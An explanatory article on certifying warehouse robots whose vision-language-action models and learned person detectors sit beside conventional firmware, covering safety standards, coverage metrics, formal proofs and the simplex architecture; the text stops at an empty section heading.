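# Firmware, controller software and AI models in the safety certification of robots

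## The software in a robot and the two meanings of integrity

Safety certification of a robot means showing, with evidence others can check, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. For software, that evidence has traditionally shown that engineers built it to a written specification, checked it against that specification and made sure nobody altered it afterwards. More and more robots now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component may detect people in a camera image or choose the robot's next movement. No engineer writes that behaviour down in advance, so much of the traditional evidence has little bearing on how the component will act. Some engineers respond by keeping learned components out of any function that safety depends on. Others want to adapt the safety standards to allow them, and others argue the safety of each system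 separately in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

### From camera image to motor

This section uses the example of a warehouse robot that drives on wheels, carries one arm with a gripper, and moves cartons between shelves and conveyors in a building where people also walk. Selko, in *Collaborative Robots Use Increases in Warehouses*, cites a market of $2.3 billion in 2026 for self-navigating bases with arms. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reported that Nomagic uses a trained model to choose its robots' movements in working warehouses and has halved the human interventions that its robots cause.

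Suppose the warehouse system instructs the example robot to put the blue carton on the conveyor. The robot's computer feeds this instruction and images from its cameras to a vision-language-action model, which outputs robot movements. *FoveaVLA* (2026), a paper on one such model, gives the usual form as π_θ(A_t | o_t, ℓ). The observation o_t consists of the current images and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, ℓ is the instruction, and θ is the weights, the numbers set by training that determine the output for a given input. The output A_t is a chunk of the next H movements. If a chunk has 50 movements and the robot makes 50 movements a second, each chunk covers one second of motion. The robot may carry out only the first part of a chunk before it runs the model again on new images. Developers commonly start from a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it further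 to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

Meanwhile a second model, the learned person detector, searches the same images for people and reports where they are.

Both outputs go to the motion controller, whose hand-written code turns commands into motion and enforces limits on speed, force and position. On the example robot, this code lowers the speed limit when the detector reports someone nearby, blocks any target outside the arm's permitted space, and calculates how each joint should move. Each motor drive has its own firmware, low-level software stored in the device, which turns the requested motion into electric current.

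The amount of hand-written code between the model and the motors varies a good deal from robot to robot. *π0.5* (2025) describes research robots with two arms on a wheeled base. The model sends target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the base, 50 times a second. Simple PD controllers track these targets, correcting each joint in proportion to its error and to how fast the error is changing. The robots have no further trajectory planning or collision detection, so a bad target from the model becomes a bad movement almost directly.

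The example robot has another path from sensor to motor that bypasses the model. Safety laser scanners sweep a flat plane around the base. A safety controller, a small dedicated computer with its own firmware, monitors the scanner signals and brakes the robot when something enters a set area called the protective field. The scanners, safety controller and brakes form a safety channel, a separate, conventionally certified set of sensors, logic and actuators that can stop the robot regardless of the model's commands.

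MiR, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, warns in its *General safety precautions* that the laser scanners are the only safety-rated sensors on its machine and cover only their own plane. Only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors have a chance of detecting an obstacle at any other height. The scanners cannot reliably detect overhangs above the plane or pallets below it, and the protective fields do not account for people's feet. A learned person detector works on the part of the scene that the scanners miss, so it is very tempting to rely on it for safety, and manufacturers need to know what that would require.

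### Safety functions and their grades

Stopping for a person is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, each safety function serves to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event" (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, divides such a function into detection, processing and switching. On the example robot, these are the jobs of the scanners, the safety controller and the brakes, respectively. Picking the right carton is not a safety function, because failing to do so would not directly raise the risk of injury.

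Standards grade safety functions by how dependable they have to be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related controls of machinery, has five performance levels, PL a to PL e. To find the level a function needs, the designer considers how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often and how long people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. Each level has a range of permitted dangerous failures per hour, which Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists in full. The last column converts the range into years of continuous running.

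| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

PL d matters most for the example robot. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2:2025 sets PL d or SIL 2 as the default for a protective stop (the automatic stop that a scanner triggers) and for holding the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. The default for the emergency stop is lower, PL c or SIL 1. A designer may depart from a default only after a more comprehensive, documented risk assessment.

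MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists a calculated rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the personnel detection function of a commercial robot. This rate is within the PL d band and equals about one failure in 155 years of continuous operation, or about six a year across a fleet of 1,000 robots. A dangerous failure here means the loss of the protection. An injury would also require someone to step in front of the robot while the protection is down.

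The level depends not only on the hourly figure but also on the arrangement of the hardware, self-tests, and precautions against a class of failure that the figure leaves out. MiR rates its emergency stop PL d, although the figure of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ would fit the band for PL e. It rates overspeed detection PL c, with a figure that would fit PL d.

A systematic failure is built in by a mistake in specification, design or training, whereas a random hardware failure happens when a sound part wears out or breaks, as when a relay sticks after years of use. If an engineer programs the protective field too short for a fully loaded robot, every robot with that program will stop too late under that load, from the first day. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia, written when IEC 61508 was still a proposal, lists "some particular combination of inputs" and particular environmental conditions among the triggers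 of systematic faults.

IEC (2022), the body behind IEC 61508, includes both random and systematic failures in the concept of safety integrity, but engineers handle the two differently. They calculate an hourly rate of random failures from the lifetimes of the components, the degree of duplication and the coverage of the self-tests. For systematic failures, IFA describes measures to avoid and control mistakes, which are stricter for higher performance levels. It counts software faults as a large share of the mistakes these measures have to catch.

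A trained model's mistakes are systematic failures. If the person detector misses someone crouching in dark overalls behind a trolley, every robot with the same weights is liable to miss them in the same scene, even though no part has worn out. An engineer could calculate an hourly failure rate for the computer that runs the detector, but even an excellent rate would not account for this kind of mistake.

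### Two properties with one name

People who work on robots meet two uses of the word "integrity". Safety integrity, as in "safety integrity level", is the degree to which people can rely on a safety function to work when they need it. The other use, which is older and broader, comes from computer security. In that sense, file integrity is the assurance that the installed firmware, software or weights are exactly the approved version, so a stored copy either has it or does not.

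The example robot can easily have file integrity without safety integrity. Its person detector may run exactly the approved weights and still miss the crouching worker, because the approved weights miss crouching workers. Likewise, hand-written firmware with the short protective field stays wrong as long as nobody changes it. MiR's manual contains a real case. Operators can mark "Forbidden zones" on the robot's map, but MiR tells them not to rely on these zones for safety, since a localization error or a blocked wheel can take the robot into one. The robot may therefore drive into the stairwell even if its map is exactly the one the site manager approved.

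A robot's software can also lose file integrity while the safety function works as well as before. Suppose a technician loads a later release of the safety controller's firmware that nobody has approved for this robot but that happens to contain no new faults. The scanners still trip and the brakes still engage as dependably as they did, but the firmware is no longer the approved version. File integrity is also lost if a developer retrains the person detector and installs the new weights without telling anyone. The new detector may well be better at finding people, but those who approved the robot have never examined it and could not say whether it is better or worse.

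File integrity matters to safety indirectly, because test results for one release of the firmware apply to a robot on the warehouse floor only if that robot runs the same release. Manufacturers commonly add a digital signature to the firmware, a cryptographic code that no longer verifies if anyone changes the file. How much the signature contributes to safety depends on the evidence that the signed version is safe.

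The standards have mostly dealt with the two properties in separate documents. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an account of the current edition by three IFA specialists, notes that IT security is outside the standard's scope, although a security problem can affect a safety function. It also notes that the standard's software chapter has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

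### Who certifies what

The example robot's safety certificate is a set of documents, and different companies sign different parts.

The maker of a laser scanner or safety controller assesses it as a subsystem and puts the result on the data sheet: a PL or SIL, an hourly failure figure, and how many years that figure holds. A designer who uses the subsystem does not have to repeat the assessment. DGUV describes adding the hourly figures as the preferred way to combine subsystems. If the scanner contributed 1 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the total for the whole function would be 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the band for PL d.

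The robot maker is responsible for the robot as it leaves the factory, and the integrator for the robot in use. Nelson Shea, who chaired the group that revised ISO 10218, explains this division in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). Part 1 of the standard covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the application, which includes the gripper, task program, workpieces, intended use and surrounding safeguards. Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration, so a warehouse company that buys an arm and a base and bolts them together takes on the integrator's duties, often without realising it.

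An outside assessor, such as DGUV Test, run by the German accident insurers, may examine a component or a complete machine and issue its own certificate. In the EU, a notified body is an officially authorised assessor, and the law determines when a manufacturer must use one.

Learned components are hard to fit into this stack. The arm and the base of a mobile robot often come from two companies with separate control software, as Selko reports, and the model may come from a third. For instance, Kawasaki Robotics supplies a warehouse arm with an open real-time control interface for external AI software, and another company, Dexterity, supplies the AI (Kawasaki Robotics, 2026). An arm maker in that position can vouch for the arm's speed limits and stopping functions, but not for the movements that another company's model will command next year. Whoever integrates the robot has to address those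 movements.

### The standards and their reach

Three standards recur here, each more specific than the last. IEC 61508 applies to safety-related electronics and software in every industry, ISO 13849 to the safety-related controls of machinery, and ISO 10218 to industrial robots. A robot designed to ISO 10218 follows that standard wherever it differs from the more general machinery standards.

The current edition of ISO 10218 dates from February 2025 and replaces that of 2011. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the text of Part 1, treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" and covers only workplaces that exclude the public and where the people present are working adults. It excludes medical robots, military robots, consumer products, service robots in public places, and the hazards of mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. ISO 10218 therefore covers the example robot's arm but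 not its driving base. For the base, Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) points to ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, which sets performance levels for detecting people and for braking. Neither standard relieves the integrator of responsibility for hazards that arise from combining the arm and the base, such as an arm that reaches beyond the base's protective field.

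The 2025 edition also specifies safety functions in far more detail. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required functions in Part 1, compared with a handful in 2011. The new edition also adds cybersecurity, though only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". Two new clauses, one on the robot's design and the other on the instruction handbook, address unauthorised access and manipulation, which brings file integrity within the scope of the main robot safety standard.

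The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published on 7 September, added both parts of the standard to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, Directive 2006/42/EC. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. It does not extend to the directive's supplementary requirements on mobility, which Part 1 marks as not covered. The listing will last only until 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive and the same decision repeals the whole list.

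## What a firmware certificate rests on, and what fails for a trained model

The hourly failure rate on a safety controller's data sheet covers only random hardware failures, not bugs in the firmware. Measuring a rate for the software directly would be very slow, since a PL d function may fail dangerously at most about once in 114 years. The standards require rigorous development instead of a failure rate for the software. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, state the principle that if developers build the software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level.

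*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) describes an exception in IEC 61508, an optional annex that lets developers credit existing software for its record in use. Software that met the requirements for SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation. New software has no such record, so its developers depend on rigour.

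In practice, rigour means a prescribed set of activities. IEC 61508 arranges them in a lifecycle that engineers usually draw as a V. On the way down, they derive safety requirements from the hazards, divide the software into modules, design each module and write the code. On the way up, they test the modules, combine them, run them on the real hardware and check the whole against the safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods for this work in ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. Some, such as coding rules, prevent faults. Reviews and tests find faults so engineers can fix them, and fault-tolerance methods keep any that remain from causing harm.

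The example robot's speed limiter is a small piece of controller software that suits these methods well. Suppose its only job is to enforce a limit of 250 mm/s on the arm when the person detector reports someone nearby or a technician has turned a key switch to reduced speed. If the measured speed is higher, the limiter requests a stop.

### Requirements and the word "person"

Engineers can get from the hazard to the limiter's code in a few steps. The hazard analysis records that a fast-moving arm could strike someone in the aisle. The engineers derive a safety goal, that the arm moves slowly when people are near, and then a software requirement, that the limiter requests a stop within 20 milliseconds if the speed exceeds 250 mm/s while either the detector's report or the key switch is on. The requirement is complete in Salay and Czarnecki's sense, because it allows exactly one output for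 each permitted input. A tester who has never seen the robot could work out the correct output for any combination of report, switch and speed.

The person detector starts with a requirement that is just as clear, to report every person within 10 metres. The next level down is harder, because the engineers would have to state which arrangements of pixels count as a person. Salay and Czarnecki try two kinds of rule. A sufficient condition identifies things that are definitely people, such as anything standing up with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. That condition misses someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm and someone whose head is behind another object. A necessary condition, such as being under 8 feet tall, rules out things that are definitely not people, but nearly every carton in the warehouse also meets it. Adding more rules does not help much, because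 "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "person".

Developers train a detector on examples because examples can cover cases that written rules leave out. But a training set is a poor replacement for a specification, because it covers only its own images, while a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. Dangerous cases are often rare, so a worker crouching in dark overalls may appear in only a handful of images or in none.

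Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe one way to specify a detector through data, which is to divide the operating conditions by features and collect examples for every combination. Each yes-or-no feature, such as crouching, dark clothing or a dirty lens, doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features give 1,048,576. They consider this approach prohibitively expensive for many applications, although researchers have found cheaper approximations.

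Engineers can still write down part of the requirement formally. Salay and Czarnecki recommend the strongest partial specification available. One useful kind is an invariant, a rule that a certain change to the input must not change the output. For example, moving the contents of an image one pixel to the right should not change a detector's classification from person to non-person. This means F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where F is the detector and g is the shift. Developers can use such rules to generate test images, to constrain training and to check the detector while it runs. But a detector that misses a crouching worker in both the original and the shifted image still satisfies this rule.

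They also propose a check before any training begins. If developers can specify a safety requirement completely, they must program it. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is specific enough to program, and anything that detects all obstacles also detects all people. The laser scanners on the example robot already work this way. But the arm has to reach for cartons, so it cannot stop for every object in front of it.

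### Tracing and review

Traceability links every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The limiter's requirement is linked to one decision in the code and a few tests. If someone changes the 250, the links show which tests to repeat. A line of code that traces back to no requirement is a warning that the software may do something nobody intended.

The detector's weights, of which there may be millions, determine its behaviour. One weight might be 0.0137, and the detector uses it in calculations for people, pallets and empty floor alike. No requirement specifies that value, and nobody could say which requirement would fail if it were 0.0140. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, cite an experiment that found meaning only in the combined activity of neurons, not in individual ones.

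*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that training can produce a different model even from the same data, and that two models may behave alike but differ greatly internally. Even if an engineer managed to map part of a detector onto its requirements, the mapping might no longer hold after the next training run.

Reviewers read code to find mistakes that tests may miss, such as a speed in metres per second that the program compares with a limit in millimetres per second. AI models can now do much of this reading. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a trial with 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the code and tried out inputs, and found 11 of the bugs from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule that the code should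 follow. When the model used another method, arguing informally that the code was correct, supplying the rule raised the count from 8 to 21. A written requirement evidently helps a great deal, even when the reviewer is good at guessing the code's purpose. In a separate round, the same kind of review found a flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let the chip run unverified firmware.

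A reviewer can learn very little from reading a detector's weights. Salay and Czarnecki observe that people could review a readable detector even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising people and would notice bad logic. But the more powerful kinds of model tend to be harder to read.

### Coverage of the code

Tests can pass because they never reach the faulty line, so engineers also measure how much of the code the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage requires the tests to make every decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) notes that DO-178C, the standard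 for aircraft software, requires MC/DC.

The limiter's decision has three conditions and therefore eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Person reported | Key switch on | Speed over 250 mm/s | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | stop |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no stop |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | stop |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no stop |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the detector's report, tests 2 and 3 only in the key switch, and tests 1 and 4 only in the speed. Branch coverage would need only tests 1 and 2. If someone had wired the key switch to the wrong input, so that the code always read it as off, those two tests would still pass, but test 3 would fail.

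The code that runs a neural network contains hardly any decisions of this kind. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The program repeats this arithmetic in every layer for every image. It therefore executes practically the same statements for a picture of an empty aisle as for a picture of a crouching worker, and only the numbers differ. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage for most of the systems they tested. The detector's developer could therefore report full coverage after testing it on one photograph with no person in it.

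### Neuron coverage as a replacement

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of code statements. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The single inputs that ran all the code each covered less than 10% of the neurons, so more tests could at least still raise neuron coverage.

The DeepXplore tool altered images to activate more neurons and to make several networks for the same task disagree. When the networks disagreed, at least one was probably wrong, so the tool could find errors without a human judge. It found thousands of errors across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total. One driving network steered correctly on one image but into the guardrail on a slightly darker version.

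Many variants followed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists criteria based on sections of each neuron's range, the boundaries of that range, or paths through the network. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) includes an adaptation of MC/DC.

The measure is useful for a certificate only if high coverage makes undiscovered faults less likely, and most evidence is against that. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several criteria with the number of faults that test sets revealed and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*,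 confirmed an earlier result that coverage-driven tests are less effective than gradient-based ones, which change an image in the direction that most increases the network's error.

By contrast, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a significant positive correlation between failed tests and the coverage of "critical pathways" in every network it examined. The experiments used small standard image sets and were designed to locate faults inside a network. They do not give a level of coverage at which a developer could stop testing.

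Neural Coverage, a leading successor from 2023, does not either. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread, instead of using a threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with a small example. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although extra tests cannot make the set less thorough. The inventors of Neural Coverage chose to ignore any test that lowers the score, but then the same four tests can score either 62.5 or 100, depending on their order. The measure also has no upper limit, so it cannot be expressed as a percentage.

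*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven neuron coverage criteria on transformer language models, whose architecture most vision-language-action models share. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32% more than merely noisy inputs. The criteria were better at tracking how varied a test set was, and did so in 26 of 33 configurations on one measure of variety and 30 on another. A developer might therefore use neuron coverage to notice that a set of test images lacks variety, but an assessor cannot treat it as an equivalent of MC/DC for neural networks.

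### Tools and grades of rigour

Evidence about source code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates the code, so the standards also set requirements for development tools. IEC 61508 classifies these tools by the harm they could do. A text editor needs little attention, but a test tool might miss a fault, and a compiler could introduce one into the running code. The limiter's developer will choose a compiler with documented evidence that it translates correctly.

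Training software resembles a compiler because it produces what the robot runs. Salay and Czarnecki assume that developers verify it against documented requirements and, ideally, qualify it as they would other tools. An engineer can check a compiler's output against the source program, but training software has no source program, only a set of examples and a score to improve. It can run without error and still produce a detector that misses a crouching worker.

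The rigour required depends on the safety level. For each SIL, IEC 61508 marks techniques as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or makes no recommendation for or against them. ISO 26262 does much the same for ASIL A to D. For example, Salay and colleagues show that the standard makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy for ASIL A and B, recommends it for ASIL C and highly recommends it for ASIL D.

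The grading assumes that more rigour leads to fewer dangerous faults. Decades of programming experience support that assumption. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki found that most good practice in machine learning had not yet been agreed and documented. A developer who wanted a detector fit for SIL 3 instead of SIL 1 would have had no agreed list of extra steps to take.

Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failure on a known test as serious, because programmers can eliminate all software errors for inputs they know about. If the limiter fails test 3, someone corrects the wiring or the code. Suppose the detector finds 9,960 of the 10,000 people in its test images. The 40 misses are known failures, but there is no line of code to correct, and retraining may fix some while causing others. Assessors traditionally accept a small failure rate for hardware, because parts wear out, but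 not for software. To justify the 40 misses, the developer needs a measured failure rate, even though software certification relies on rigorous development in place of one.

One entry in IEC 61508 mentions AI directly. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the 2010 edition does not recommend AI for fault correction, because such a system reconfigures itself while it runs. Zhang and Li take the standard's stance on AI to mean that the standard does not apply to neural networks. That seems too broad for the example robot, whose person detector corrects no faults and does not reconfigure itself if the developer freezes its weights after training. Zhang and Li themselves note that a network with fixed weights acts deterministically, but the other obstacles to certifying one remain.

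### The assessments of 2018 and 2019

Several researchers have gone through the standards item by item and found that more carries over than these obstacles might suggest. In 2017, Salay and colleagues looked at 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to individual modules. About 40% of those 34, such as the rule against using a variable name twice, made no sense for a trained model. The rest applied directly or with some adaptation. Testing at boundary values, for instance, works the same way whatever is inside the module. Engineers can also inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing weights at random.

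In their 2018 assessment of all 83 methods, Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share remains usable under each of the two main obstacles, a missing specification and an unreadable model. They gave each method a weight of 2 where ISO 26262 highly recommends it and 1 where it recommends it, then averaged the usable share over the four ASILs. With a readable model but no specification, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remained usable. With a specification but an unreadable model, 26% of verification and 97% of testing remained usable. A person detector usually has both problems, so its shares can be no higher than 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

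They also went through the requirements behind those methods one at a time.

| Subject of the ISO 26262 requirement | Salay and Czarnecki's verdict for a trained model |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Generally not applicable |
| Specification of safety requirements | Partly applicable, with a partial specification plus requirements for the data |
| Fault tolerance in the architecture | Applicable |
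| Design principles for code | Not applicable |
| Module testing | Generally applicable, with some methods adapted |
| Structural coverage | Not directly applicable, but similar measures could serve |
| Match between test and operating environment | Applicable, and more important than for ordinary code |
| Verification of the finished module | Generally applicable, but highly dependent on a readable model |

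To fill the gaps, they wrote 12 new requirements, mostly about data, training and the choice of model. Under one of them, developers must analyse why the model passed or failed a test, since it might pass for the wrong reason. For example, a person detector that had only learned to recognise high-visibility vests could do very well on test images from a warehouse where everyone wore one.

Zhang and Li did a similar exercise for IEC 61508 in 2019. They retrieved 950 papers, selected 83 and matched these to the standard's lifecycle. The major activities, from evaluating the software architecture to testing modules, integrating them with the hardware and verifying the software, were "still valid" for neural networks, but most needed new techniques. Zhang and Li also looked at 19 combinations of a lifecycle phase and a property that the evidence should have, such as completeness or repeatability,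 and found no papers for eight of them.

Later reviewers were less hopeful about applying the existing standards to models. Tambon and colleagues examined 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that no certification method for machine-learning software yet existed. In their view, a specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. Rueß and Burton concluded in 2022 that established standards such as ISO 26262 "cannot readily be applied to AI systems", and they doubted that a fixed list of activities would work well for AI. Of the 2018 conclusions, the one on structural coverage now looks weakest, because the similar measures it relied on were neuron coverage and its variants. Standards bodies have meanwhile started to write separate documents for AI.

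### The ordinary software around the model

Besides its weights, a learned component includes the code that developers write to load and label the images, train the model and run the finished model on the robot. This code has the same kinds of bugs as other software. For example, the training program might mirror some images to get more examples but leave the boxes that mark the people where they were. Or the training code might read colours in the order red, green, blue, while the robot's code reads them as blue, green, red. Either mistake can make the detector much worse without producing an error message.

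Requirements, tracing, review and code coverage all work on such faults. An engineer can require every box to move with its image and test that it does. The robot's code must match the training software's outputs on a set of reference images, within a stated tolerance, and deliver each answer in time for the arm to react. Salay and Czarnecki found that interface and resource tests apply directly. Rueß and Burton have doubts about the standards, but think that developers can and probably should keep using proven techniques for the deterministic parts of an AI system.

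The processors that run the model also need attention. Zhang and Li found seven studies on how well these processors withstand errors, and the studies covered only particular kinds of error, such as those caused by radiation.

### Proofs for conventional code

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a formal proof covers every permitted input, within stated assumptions. Someone writes the specification in mathematical language, the proof shows step by step that the program meets it, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for high SILs, as Zhang and Li note, but the effort required has kept most developers from using them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

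The cost of formal verification is now falling fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, which no person has to read (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Kleppmann had argued in *Prediction* (2025) that proofs suit language models particularly well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates along the way.

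The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, for inputs under 64 MB in a modelled processor and operating system, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude derived the specifications from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs. Practically all software is required not to crash, so that requirement gives little information about what a particular library is for.

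A safety function needs a more specific requirement, and Metz stresses in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how the software should behave before an AI system can prove that it does. This is easy for the limiter. Let P mean that the detector reports a person, K that the key switch is on, and v the measured speed in mm/s. Leaving timing aside, the theorem is that whenever (P or K) and v > 250, the program requests a stop. A proof would cover every speed and every combination of inputs, while the four MC/DC tests cover four cases. But it would not reveal a mistake in the requirement itself, such as a limit of 250 mm/s that is dangerously fast for an arm with a sharp gripper.

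For the detector, a developer could prove that the surrounding code never reads outside its memory and that it carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. Researchers can also prove some narrow properties of networks. But the theorem that matters most for safety would have to cover every image that shows a person, and nobody can write that condition in a form that a proof checker accepts. The limiter's theorem takes P as given, so if the detector misses the crouching worker and the key switch is off, a limiter with a complete proof will let the arm move at full speed.

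## Keeping the model outside the safety function

The proof for the speed limiter assumes that the person detector's report is correct. One approach to certification avoids this weakness by keeping every learned component out of the safety functions. Its supporters certify only a conventional safety channel and treat the model as untrusted, assuming it might command any movement, however dangerous. If the channel keeps people safe even then, the certificate does not depend on the quality of the model.

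Keeping the model outside the safety function is attractive because nobody has to define a person in pixels or trace each of the model's weights to a requirement. Engineers already know how to specify, test and grade the safety channel. A mistake that training has built into the model may make a warehouse robot drop a carton or stop needlessly, but it should not injure anyone as long as the channel catches its consequences. An integrator can also use another company's model without knowing how that company trained it.

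### From proposed movement to stop

Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, calls the output of a vision-language-action model "a proposal, not a command". Controllers on the robot keep the final authority to stop it.

On the example robot, the model proposes a chunk of movements towards the blue carton. While the arm carries them out, the safety controller reads the distance to the nearest object from the laser scanners and the arm's speed from sensors in the joints. If someone enters an outer warning field, the safety controller lowers the speed limit. If they enter the protective field, or the arm exceeds its speed limit, it applies the brakes. The safety controller never receives the camera images, the instruction or the model's output, and it would work the same way if a technician were steering the arm with a joystick.

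The robot can also slow down gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells that multiply the normal speed by a factor s(d), where d is the smallest distance between the person and the robot. As d increases from d₀, the edge of the protective field, to d₁, the edge of the warning field, the factor rises linearly from 0 to 1, so s(d) = (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀). If the protective field extends to 2 m and the warning field to 4 m, the arm moves at half its normal speed when a person is 3 m away.

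ISO 10218 calls this method speed and separation monitoring. It also allows power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person if the contact stays below set limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the standard's 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. The edition distinguishes between a blow that the person can recoil from and contact that traps them. An engineer can measure the force of a contact without knowing why the model moved the arm.

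### The simplex architecture

The idea of supervising an untrusted controller is much older than AI models for robots. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi proposed the simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) so that factories could upgrade software without stopping production. In one of their examples, a research department had improved a plant's yield with a fairly minor software change. The line manager blocked the change because the technician who wrote the control program had left and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the whole process.

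Running several copies of the software would not have helped. If three computers vote and engineers upgrade one, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty output wins the vote. Sha and colleagues therefore monitored the effect on the plant instead of comparing the controllers' outputs. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A new controller could act without restriction while the plant was in an operational state, and a trusted safety unit took over if the plant left those states.

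Sha and colleagues gave a demonstration in which a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they wanted. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could make the balancing better but not worse.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers can verify and a fast one that they can't. The fast program rearranges the list through a verified interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. A quick check then shows whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

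A movement is harder to check than a sorted list, because its consequences come later. Sha proposes checking whether the simple controller could still recover after the movement. The Boeing 777 applies this principle by pairing its complex normal flight control software with a secondary controller that uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

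*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same arrangement to deep learning. A trained model is the high-performance controller, and a monitor switches between it and a simple safe controller. On the example robot, the safe controller only has to brake. A situation is recoverable if the arm can still stop before it reaches anyone, so the engineers need to know the arm's stopping distance.

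### The protective separation distance

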